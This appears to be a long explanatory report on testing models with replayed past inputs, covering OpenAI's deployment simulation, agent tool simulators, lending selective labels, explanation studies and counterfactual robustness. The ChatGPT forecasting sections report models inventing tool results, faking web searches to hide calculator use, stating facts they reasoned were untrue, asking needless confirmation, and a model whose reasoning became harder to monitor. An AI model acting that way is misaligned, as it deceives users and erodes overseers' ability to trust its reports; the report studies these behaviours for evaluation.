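To find out why the models disagree, the bank has to edit the replayed application and run both models on the edited version. With the debt set to 0, both give a score of 1.6, so the disagreement comes from debt. If the bank instead raises the income to 50, both models approve her, but their scores still differ by 0.45. Comparing scores is therefore safer than comparing decisions. For a language model, it is safer to compare refusal rates over repeated runs.

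### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest published test of replay comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used it to forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave. Their method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
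2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a language model with fixed instructions label each response for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same labelling to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

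They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The conversations all came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's use.

The 20 kinds of misbehaviour included disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and deceptive conduct, such as inventing the results of a web search. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts and hypotheses in advance. It filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. These final forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

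Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two baselines. One assumes that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.4 system card that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic, so the team had to convert them into forecasts by fitting a line for each kind of content, relating three earlier models' test results to their real rates. Because each line is fitted to only three points, this baseline is easier to beat on rates than on the direction of change.

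### How good the forecasts were

When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the Challenging Prompts baseline. Three of the baseline's six misses concerned extremist content, where it predicted no direction because no model had failed any of the prompts. In the other ten cases, the simulation led by only 9 to 7. Nine of the 13 cases came from earlier releases, which the team analysed in retrospect.

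Predicting the actual rates was harder. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
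| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast a sharp fall in the rate of calculator hacking, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. A developer relying on it would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The data did not support the team's main hypothesis, that the simulation would beat the assumption of unchanged rates (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average. Single bad forecasts affect that average heavily, and without the one for untrue facts, the simulation would have had the better average.

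Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the 9 others. This is a reasonable defence, because large changes matter most to a developer. But a developer can't trust the forecasts only for the behaviours whose rates will change that much, because nobody knows before a release which ones they are.

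The simulation predicted rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of content (p = 0.047). The team does not treat this as confirmation, because it corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts from 6 March, the only ones filed before the release, beat neither baseline by a statistically significant margin.

Across all the releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Errors of that size may be acceptable for deciding which problems to work on first, but forecasts are occasionally off by a factor of 20, so any single one is hard to rely on.

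The automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested less. It finds calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, when applied to a simulation of that release. This was the only new kind the team knew of in these ChatGPT conversations, so the search has succeeded only once, on a fairly common behaviour.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from real use, for example in how web searches work, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate the two, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations after the release. The inputs then match real use, so any remaining gap comes from the replay environment:

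forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate on the new inputs) × (rate on the new inputs / real rate)

Suppose that replaying the old inputs gives a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000, replaying the new inputs gives 8, and the real rate is 20. The change in inputs made the forecast too high by a factor of 1.25, and the replay environment made it too low by a factor of 2.5. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast from the old inputs is half the real rate.

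For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the replayed responses with different software from what ChatGPT's users get. They have since fixed this.

The other error reflects both changes in what users want and the old model's earlier replies, which remain in the replayed conversations and which GPT-5.4 might not have written. Use also varies over time even when the model doesn't change. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more over the weeks of a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may account for some of this. The team suggests replaying only the most recent conversations.

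Small errors from changed inputs are encouraging, but the four models belong to one series and came out within eight months. A model with very different abilities could attract requests that old conversations do not contain.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replay is harder for agents, which are language models that use tools to take actions such as running commands or editing files. An agent's next action depends on what its tools return, and the files it worked on may have changed since the original session. Running an untested model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

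The simplest solution is to give the new model the tool results in the old record. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes this for an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. Engineers check whether the new model draws the same conclusions as the old one at each step and reaches the same diagnosis. Vispute and Kadam have not yet published results. The approach is limited because the record has no results for tool calls that only the new model makes.

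Williams and colleagues fill that gap with another language model that makes up plausible tool results. They tested this simulator on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original session, past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time.

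In the realism test, a GPT-5.4 judge had to pick the real continuation of a session over a simulated one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to chance. A different judge might still spot the difference, and a convincing simulated result can be wrong in a way that changes what the agent does next. As a more direct check, replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones.

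OpenAI has continued to use this method. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. But OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the model's monitorability has decreased. In the ChatGPT study, the language model that labelled deceptive conduct read the new model's reasoning. If the Astra simulation worked the same way, warnings could have fallen partly because the labelling missed some misbehaviour.

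### Replay with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models. Their forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

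*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. Replaying WildChat conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although none of the original conversations could have contained it. The predictions were much less accurate for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for these six about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for a group of eight behaviours that includes all six, so a few extreme errors may explain it. The weakness is plausible, since two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting.

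Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging the responses. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Because Petri targets rare, serious misconduct and WildChat consists of ordinary chats, Sheahan and Carroll wonder whether both mostly measure how good a model is in general.

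### Nubank's simulated customers

Once the new model has replied, the user's next recorded message still answers the old model's reply. Replaying only a single response avoids this mismatch. Williams and colleagues found no clear benefit from simulating more than one response, but a customer service agent often needs several to solve a problem.

In *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), the digital bank Nubank uses a language model to play a customer who reacts to whatever the agent writes, and the agent's tools return made-up data. Nubank uses past conversations only to set up and check the simulation, so this is not strictly replay.

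For the check, the team used four versions of an agent that handled questions about card deliveries. A language model looked for five kinds of failure in 250 simulated conversations per version and 1,000 real ones. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. Simulated and real failure scores had a correlation of 0.74, but with only four versions this could easily be chance. A simpler simulator, built by prompting a language model directly, ranked the best version last.

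The simulated customers also wrote far too much, typically 111 words per conversation compared with 19 for real customers. When seven Nubank experts read a mixture of transcripts, they correctly identified 84% of the real conversations and 70% of the simulated ones.

Alcobaça and colleagues argue that a simulation can be useful for screening without being perfect, because a live test with real customers follows. They used their simulation to develop an agent that handled more kinds of card request than its predecessor, the delivery agent. The chosen version of the new agent transferred customers to a human unnecessarily in 16.0% of simulated conversations, compared with 22.4% for the first version. In the live test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the delivery agent. That gain reflects every change between the two agents,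 so it can't be credited to the simulation alone.

The team then tried 29 configurations of the agent, several using free-to-download models, in over 16,000 simulated conversations. The model it picked, Qwen3.5-122B, failed to look up required information in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model in use. Engineers reduced these failures by rewriting the prompt before the new model served any customers. In the live test, the new model raised the share of customers served without a human by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. This is good evidence that screening can find a worthwhile candidate, but it doesn't show how many good candidates the simulation rejected, because only those that passed went on to a live test.

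### Outcomes missing from past records

A language model can judge a replayed chat response by reading it, but judging a loan decision requires knowing whether the applicant repays. If a new loan model would approve an applicant whom the old one refused, the bank has no repayment record for her.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that this problem is usually called *selective labels*, and that lenders call their attempts to fill in the missing outcomes *reject inference*. The missing outcomes can differ greatly from the observed ones. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those it had approved in the normal way.

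Selection can't explain all of that difference. Monedo's files contain 39,579 accepted and 18,047 refused applications. Even if every refused applicant had defaulted, the overall default rate would have been only 58%. The random loans may date from a different period, or the files may omit some refusals.

To fill the gap, *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates the risk of refused mortgage applicants from how they handled credit cards, car loans and other credit, which more than 90% of the applicants in its sample had. These are real repayment records, though someone who keeps up with a car loan may still struggle with a mortgage. Kozodoi and colleagues instead take each refused applicant's estimated risk from an earlier credit model, simulate outcomes at random with those probabilities, and average the results over many draws. Their estimates of a new model's performance therefore depend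 on how accurately the earlier model estimated risk for the applicants it was used to refuse.

### Inverse-probability estimates

If the old decisions were partly random, their recorded outcomes can be used to estimate how a new model would have performed. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) describes the simplest case, a website that shows readers articles picked at random. To evaluate a new method of choosing articles, the evaluator keeps only the logged events where the new method would have picked the same article. These events are a fair sample of how readers would respond to the new method, but with 20 articles to choose from, about 95% of the log is discarded.

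The old choices do not have to be equally likely, as long as their probabilities are known. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) notes that the method extends to that case at the cost of noisier estimates. Each recorded outcome then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of having been recorded. For a lender, the estimate is

default rate = (1/n) × Σ (defaultᵢ / pᵢ)

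Here n is the number of past applicants whom the new model would approve. The sum covers only those whom the bank actually approved. In it, defaultᵢ is 1 if applicant i defaulted and 0 if they repaid the loan, and pᵢ is the chance that the bank would approve applicant i.

Suppose a bank had 200 applicants and randomly approved 80% of those with low debt and 20% of those with high debt. The new model would approve everyone.

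| Debt | Applicants | Approved | Defaulted | Each default counts as | Estimated defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 80 | 8 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 10 |
| High | 100 | 20 | 10 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 50 |

Of the 100 loans the bank made, 18% ended in default. The weighted estimate for the new model is 60 defaults among 200 applicants, or 30%. It is higher because people with high debt made up half of the applicants but only a fifth of the borrowers. The estimate is also less stable. Two more defaults in the high-debt group would raise it to 35%, because each default counts more when the borrower had a smaller chance of approval.

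The method fails if the new model would approve some people whom the bank had no chance of approving. If the bank had refused everyone with high debt, that row would contain no defaults to weight, and the formula would give a misleadingly low default rate of 5% (10 defaults among 200 applicants). More data collected under the same approval policy would not correct the estimate.

Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, examined 390,644 applications to the US lender LendingClub from 2012. Of these, 180,903 came from applicants with credit scores below the company's minimum of 660, none of whom got a loan. To say anything about them, Mansouri had to assume that the pattern among borrowers continued below the cut-off.

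He then compared three credit models by the average error in the worst 5% of their predictions. The model with the lowest error on borrowers had the highest error on the estimates for all applicants. Almost half of those applicants fall in the range without data, so this doesn't establish which model is best, but it means that a lender who tested only on past borrowers could easily pick the wrong one.

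The weights can also mislead even when every applicant had some chance of approval. Suppose loan officers approved the high-debt applicants who had just found better jobs, and the files don't mention jobs. The 20 borrowers would then be safer than the 80 people refused, and counting each borrower five times would make high debt look less risky than it is.

Mansouri addresses this by reporting a range. The user sets a limit on the factor by which the odds of default may differ between people with and without a recorded outcome who look the same on file. In the example above, a limit of 2 means that if half of the high-debt borrowers defaulted, between a third and two-thirds of the high-debt applicants who were refused would have. Applying the limit to both groups widens the 30% estimate to a range of about 23% to 37%.

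He tested the approach by hiding more than half of the outcomes of real loans, so that the odds differed by a factor of up to 3. When he assumed no difference, the method ranked every pair of models and got 16 of 120 comparisons wrong. With the correct limit of 3, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs in the stricter half of the test, all correctly, and left the other 23 undecided. A bank with real refusals would not know the correct limit and would have to justify the one it chose.

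Random approvals avoid both problems, because everyone in the draw has a known chance of getting a loan and nothing missing from the files affects who gets one. But the lender loses money when borrowers don't repay. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random loans went bad, though the company would have made some of those bad loans anyway.

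## Whether explanations help people decide, tested on past cases

Past cases can also show whether explanations help the people who make the decisions. Suppose a loan officer makes the final decision on the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15. The officer sees the model's score of 0.7 and a note that an income of 47.5 would have changed the model's answer. The note describes the model accurately, but the officer has to judge whether the applicant would repay. If the model is wrong about her, the note may not reveal the mistake.

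Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a general version of this point. A program computes the explanation from the case and the model's answer, so it can't add any information about repayment that these two lack. An ideal reasoner who already had both would decide equally well without it:

best expected result (case + answer + explanation) = best expected result (case + answer)

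An explanation can help people by drawing attention to things they overlooked. It can also waste their time or make a wrong answer more convincing. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations brought no significant improvement.

### The comparison a test needs

Past cases with known outcomes make such an experiment harmless. People decide the cases again, researchers compare their decisions with what really happened, and nobody gains or loses a loan. The test needs three conditions:

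1. People see only the data on each case.
2. They see the data and the model's score.
3. They see the data, the score and an explanation.

The effect of an explanation is the difference between decisions made with the model's score alone and decisions made with both the score and the explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a study of five anaesthetists for having no score-only condition, so its gains may have come entirely from the model's predictions.

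*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a heatmap also showed which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The heatmap added only 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only condition, readers might have credited the heatmap with the full 6-point gain.

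A fake explanation is another useful control. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced a model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7.

### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran the three-way comparison with three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed an online retailer's past transactions for which its model's predictions had been uncertain. Half were fraudulent. LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter generated the explanations, each of which listed the six features that had most influenced the model's score.

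Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study a year later with the same analysts but made it more like their normal work. They kept the real fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts escalate doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They also measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose. They added two control groups of transactions, whose explanations listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

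| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Time per case, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
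| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s |

In the first study, the score made the analysts less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover much of the loss. In the second, the score made them more accurate and explanations added nothing. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the first study's gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. The studies therefore differ mainly in how the score affected accuracy.

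The second study found no significant difference in lost revenue between the score alone and any explanation. Explanations slowed the analysts down, though not significantly for LIME. The score had saved them 28 seconds per case, mostly because they escalated fewer cases and the researchers counted each escalation as ten extra minutes.

Genuine explanations also made the analysts more confident, without improving their decisions. The analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with a genuine explanation. Random and irrelevant features did not raise their confidence, so they could apparently tell good explanations from bad ones.

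### How accuracy can rise while money is lost

Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that missing a fraud costs the retailer three times the value of the purchase, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. They put the cost of blocking a genuine purchase at 0.8 times its value, because the customer may pay another way, but the retailer also has a small chance of losing their future business.

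Suppose an analyst reviews 100 purchases of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent.

| Decisions | Frauds missed | Genuine purchases blocked | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the score | 7 | 10 | 83% | 7 × $300 + 10 × $80 = $2,900 |
| With score and explanation | 10 | 4 | 86% | 10 × $300 + 4 × $80 = $3,320 |
| Approve everything | 15 | 0 | 85% | 15 × $300 = $4,500 |

The explanation makes the analyst more willing to approve purchases. This prevents six cheap errors but causes three expensive ones, so accuracy rises by 3 percentage points, but the retailer loses $420 more.

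The results for LIME follow this pattern. Analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue, although the differences from the score alone could be due to chance. Accuracy is a poor measure here because approving every transaction would have been about 85% accurate, which is higher than the analysts' accuracy in any condition.

### Why the two studies disagree

The fraud rate explains part of the reversal. The analysts in the first study missed at least about two-thirds of the frauds in every condition, perhaps because they expected fraud to be as rare as in their usual work. Missed frauds reduce accuracy much more when half of the cases are fraudulent. If the analysts had had the same rates of missed frauds and false alarms in a sample with 15% fraud, they would have been about 77% accurate with data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations.

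The data-only condition would then no longer rank first, but the score condition would still rank last. With the score, the analysts caught 25% of frauds in the first study and 49% in the second. The balanced sample may have confused them, or they may have learned to use the score by the second study. The option to escalate could also have helped.

Nobody can separate these causes, because the second study changed several things at once. In both studies, the analysts also saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice could have affected the comparisons within each study. With only three analysts, neither result is strong evidence of how other people would use the explanations.

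Accuracy itself moved in opposite directions in the two studies, so the change in the measure of success didn't cause the reversal. It did change what the second study implied, because the score clearly improved accuracy over the data alone but made no significant difference to lost revenue. Judged by revenue, the score's main benefit was speed.

### Predicting the model and deciding with its help

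Unlike participants in tests of simulatability, the fraud analysts never had to predict the model's score. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examined whether success at such tests means better decisions, by comparing predicting an AI's output with making decisions with its help. Both tasks used photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

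In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers and were right 64% of the time, whether the explanation showed similar plates of food or ingredients. In another, 102 people judged the food themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, those who saw similar plates answered correctly 63% of the time, compared with 48% for those who saw ingredients.

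The prediction task therefore did not reveal an important difference between the explanations. People's opinions were misleading too, because most of those making real judgments preferred and trusted the ingredient lists even though the lists made them worse at catching the AI's errors.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people pay different amounts of attention in the two tasks. To predict the AI's answer, people have to study the explanation, but when judging the food they can skip it and accept the recommendation. The experiments compared only two kinds of explanation and used different people for each task, so they don't show how closely the two skills are related. They do show that people can predict the AI equally well with either kind of explanation and still make better decisions with one of them.

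Explanations did help overall, raising accuracy from 68% with recommendations alone to 74%. But people who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%.

### Tests of counterfactual explanations

The fraud studies tested only feature attributions, and Amarasinghe and colleagues list counterfactual explanations among the methods still to try. Their result is a reason for caution, because counterfactuals also take time to read and describe the model instead of the fraud. A counterfactual could still be more useful to someone who knows something the model does not. If a loan officer learns that cutting the debt by 5 would lead to approval, and knows the applicant has just paid off a car loan of that size, she has a good reason to overrule the refusal. An attribution that only ranked debt first would not tell her whether the payment was large enough.

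Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested whether explanations help people decide on loan applications. They asked 288 people, few of whom had any lending experience, to accept or reject eight applications from a public dataset. One group had no AI help, another saw an AI's prediction without an explanation, and four saw the prediction with different kinds of explanation. The counterfactual group saw three altered versions of each application, generated by DiCE.

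Cau and Spano found that people were more accurate with counterfactual explanations, but the result (p = 0.0149) missed the threshold of 0.01 they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The abstract still reports that the explanations "enhanced overall accuracy". Decisions counted as correct if they matched the acceptance or refusal on file, so the study did not measure whether people became better at judging who would repay.

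In a later exploratory analysis, counterfactuals appeared to more than double the odds of a correct decision when the AI was wrong and to make almost no difference when it was right. That would be valuable, since an explanation is most useful when it exposes an error. But the AI was wrong about only three of the eight loans, so the pattern may depend on those particular loans.

Whether explanations help may also depend on how accurate people believe the AI is. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested explanations of business process forecasts on participants who had been told that the AI's accuracy was either high or low. Counterfactual explanations improved performance mainly among those told it was low, perhaps because they examined the explanations more critically.

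The form of the counterfactual could also matter. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. Some saw a single counterfactual (for a loan, this might be "an income of 48"), and others saw a range ("an income between 48 and 53"). Only the people who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than those who saw the AI's prediction with no explanation.

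Röber and colleagues overstate this result when they call it clear evidence that ranges are superior. Single counterfactuals came close to a significant improvement (p = 0.079) and did not differ significantly from ranges. People who saw ranges also chose to rely on the AI more often when they had full information about a house. The study did not vary the AI's accuracy, so it can't show whether they would have relied on a bad model just as readily.

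None of the explanations made people better at predicting the AI's own estimates, so a prediction test would not have shown the benefit of ranges. Similarly, the prediction test with food photographs did not show the benefit of similar plates.

### Explanations from language models in medicine

Recent experiments have tested how language models' explanations affect doctors' decisions on real or realistic cases. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 past cases with scans. One group worked alone. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

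Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than its diagnosis. Some of the 7.2-point gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it did not.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. A statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favoured the reasoning. But they found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. They point out that this second check leaves out cases where the advice made the most difference.

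They also argue that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes. It helped more than the list of five diagnoses did, but apparently no more than a bare answer. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when it headed the list, 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw little more than the diagnosis.

Evidence attached to an answer can also make a mistake more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study didn't test the model's answers without citations, so it can't show how much the citations contributed.

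In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the model's answer in its citations, compared with 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one citation supported it. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because a physician who already found the wrong answer convincing might have been more willing to see support for it.

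Better judgment may not lead to different decisions. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues gave clinicians short patient descriptions with a model's estimate of the risk of death. The estimates improved the clinicians' prognoses but did not change their decisions about referring patients to palliative care or discussing future care with them. The study did not test explanations, but Parikh and colleagues suggest adding them next.

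## When results from test inputs fail to hold in use

A bank tests its model on invented and past applicants to find out how it will treat real ones. The tests support a conclusion about real applicants only if four premises are true:

1. The model that the bank tested is the model it uses.
2. The test inputs resemble the inputs to come.
3. The model treats a test as it treats real use.
4. Using the model and explaining its answers do not change the situation.

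### Retrained models

Suppose the bank tells the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 that an income of 47.5 would get her the loan. She finds a job that pays 47.5 and reapplies a year later, but the bank has raised its threshold from 1.0 to 1.1. Her new score is 1.0, so the bank refuses her again, and she would now need an income of 50.

Minimal counterfactuals are fragile because they lie on the decision boundary or just past it. If refitting the model is equally likely to move the boundary in either direction, about half of them will fail, even if few other decisions change.

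Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested whether counterfactuals still work after a model changes, using neural networks trained on four datasets. They generated counterfactuals for each network and then made 200 altered versions of it, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. These included retraining from a new random starting point, resampling the training data, changing the architecture and slightly altering the weights. The table shows how many counterfactuals still worked on average, and how far the counterfactuals were from the original inputs.

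| Method | Still valid, breast cancer data | Still valid, credit data | Distance, credit data |
|---|---|---|---|
| APΔS | 58.5% | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 67.8% | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| Nearest real case | 94.8% | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.37 |

Almost half of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method failed on the credit data. Yet resampling the training data changed only about 5% of the networks' ordinary predictions across the four datasets, and the other kinds of change altered fewer.

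RobX looks for counterfactuals further inside the approved region. It makes many small random changes to a candidate counterfactual and checks that the model's approval score stays high and steady. If the score doesn't, RobX moves the candidate towards a real approved case that passes the check. For the loan applicant, it might recommend an income of 52, which scores 1.18 and would still meet the higher threshold. But she would have to earn 4.5 more than the original model required, which would be unnecessary if the threshold never changed.

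APΔS shows that robustness doesn't always require a larger change to the input. On the credit data, its counterfactuals were closer than those of Wachter and colleagues' method and survived far more often. But APΔS protects only against small changes to a network's weights. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals survived such changes, but only 11% survived retraining from a new starting point. A bank that refits its model from scratch should therefore choose a method tested on refitted models.

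Another approach is to generate counterfactuals that a collection of plausible models would approve. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user set the minimum average probability of approval across the collection. For its own tests, the bank can simply rerun every counterfactual each time it refits the model.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

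The tested model may also differ from the one in use because the bank chose among several good candidates. In an example from *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025), two equally accurate models refuse the same applicant. One would approve her if she earned £5,000 more, the other only if she earned £15,000 more.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured how much disagreement among models matters, using 24 linear models of similar accuracy built from German credit data. Each rejected applicant could change their features by a straight-line distance of at most 2, measured after dividing each feature by its standard deviation.

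Within that limit, a successful change existed for 92.5% of applicant-model pairs. For 64.4% of applicants, every model had a successful change, though not necessarily the same one. For 57.2%, a single change succeeded on all 24 models. Most of the drop from 92.5% to 57.2% therefore came from applicants for whom at least one model had no successful change within the limit. Only 7.2 percentage points came from applicants who had a successful change for each model but no single change that worked for all of them.

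Jabbari's method for finding a common change works as follows:

1. Give every model the same weight.
2. Find the change within the limit that best satisfies the weighted models.
3. Give more weight to the models that still score the changed applicant poorly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually for 200 rounds.

This succeeded for 57.1% of applicants, nearly the maximum possible. Raising the limit to 5 increased the success rate to 99.7%, so larger changes overcame most of the disagreement.

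The method is less reliable for models outside the chosen set. In a separate test at the lower limit, its counterfactuals were valid under all 24 chosen models for 57.0% of applicants, but under all 50 new models for only 35.5%. On another credit dataset, they were always valid under all 24 original models but never under all 50 new ones. A bank that has not settled on a model needs to include candidates like the one it will eventually use, or its robust counterfactuals may not be valid under that model.

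### New kinds of input and rare failures

A bank might test its model on last year's applicants and then start lending to students, who have low incomes and large debts. The test results still hold for last year's applicants but provide little evidence about the students, because a complex model may behave differently on kinds of inputs that the tests didn't cover.

Williams and colleagues list several reasons why a chatbot's future conversations may differ from its past ones, including world events, seasonal habits and new software tools. A change in privacy rules could also alter which past conversations a developer may replay. The researchers therefore treat each forecast as conditional on the conversations they sampled.

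Rare failures can escape even a perfectly representative sample. Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in every 10 million conversations, a rate that Williams and colleagues use as an example. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in a sample of 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs in about 1 in 10 million conversations, a developer would need to sample about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it. In use, 100 million conversations would contain about 10 such failures.

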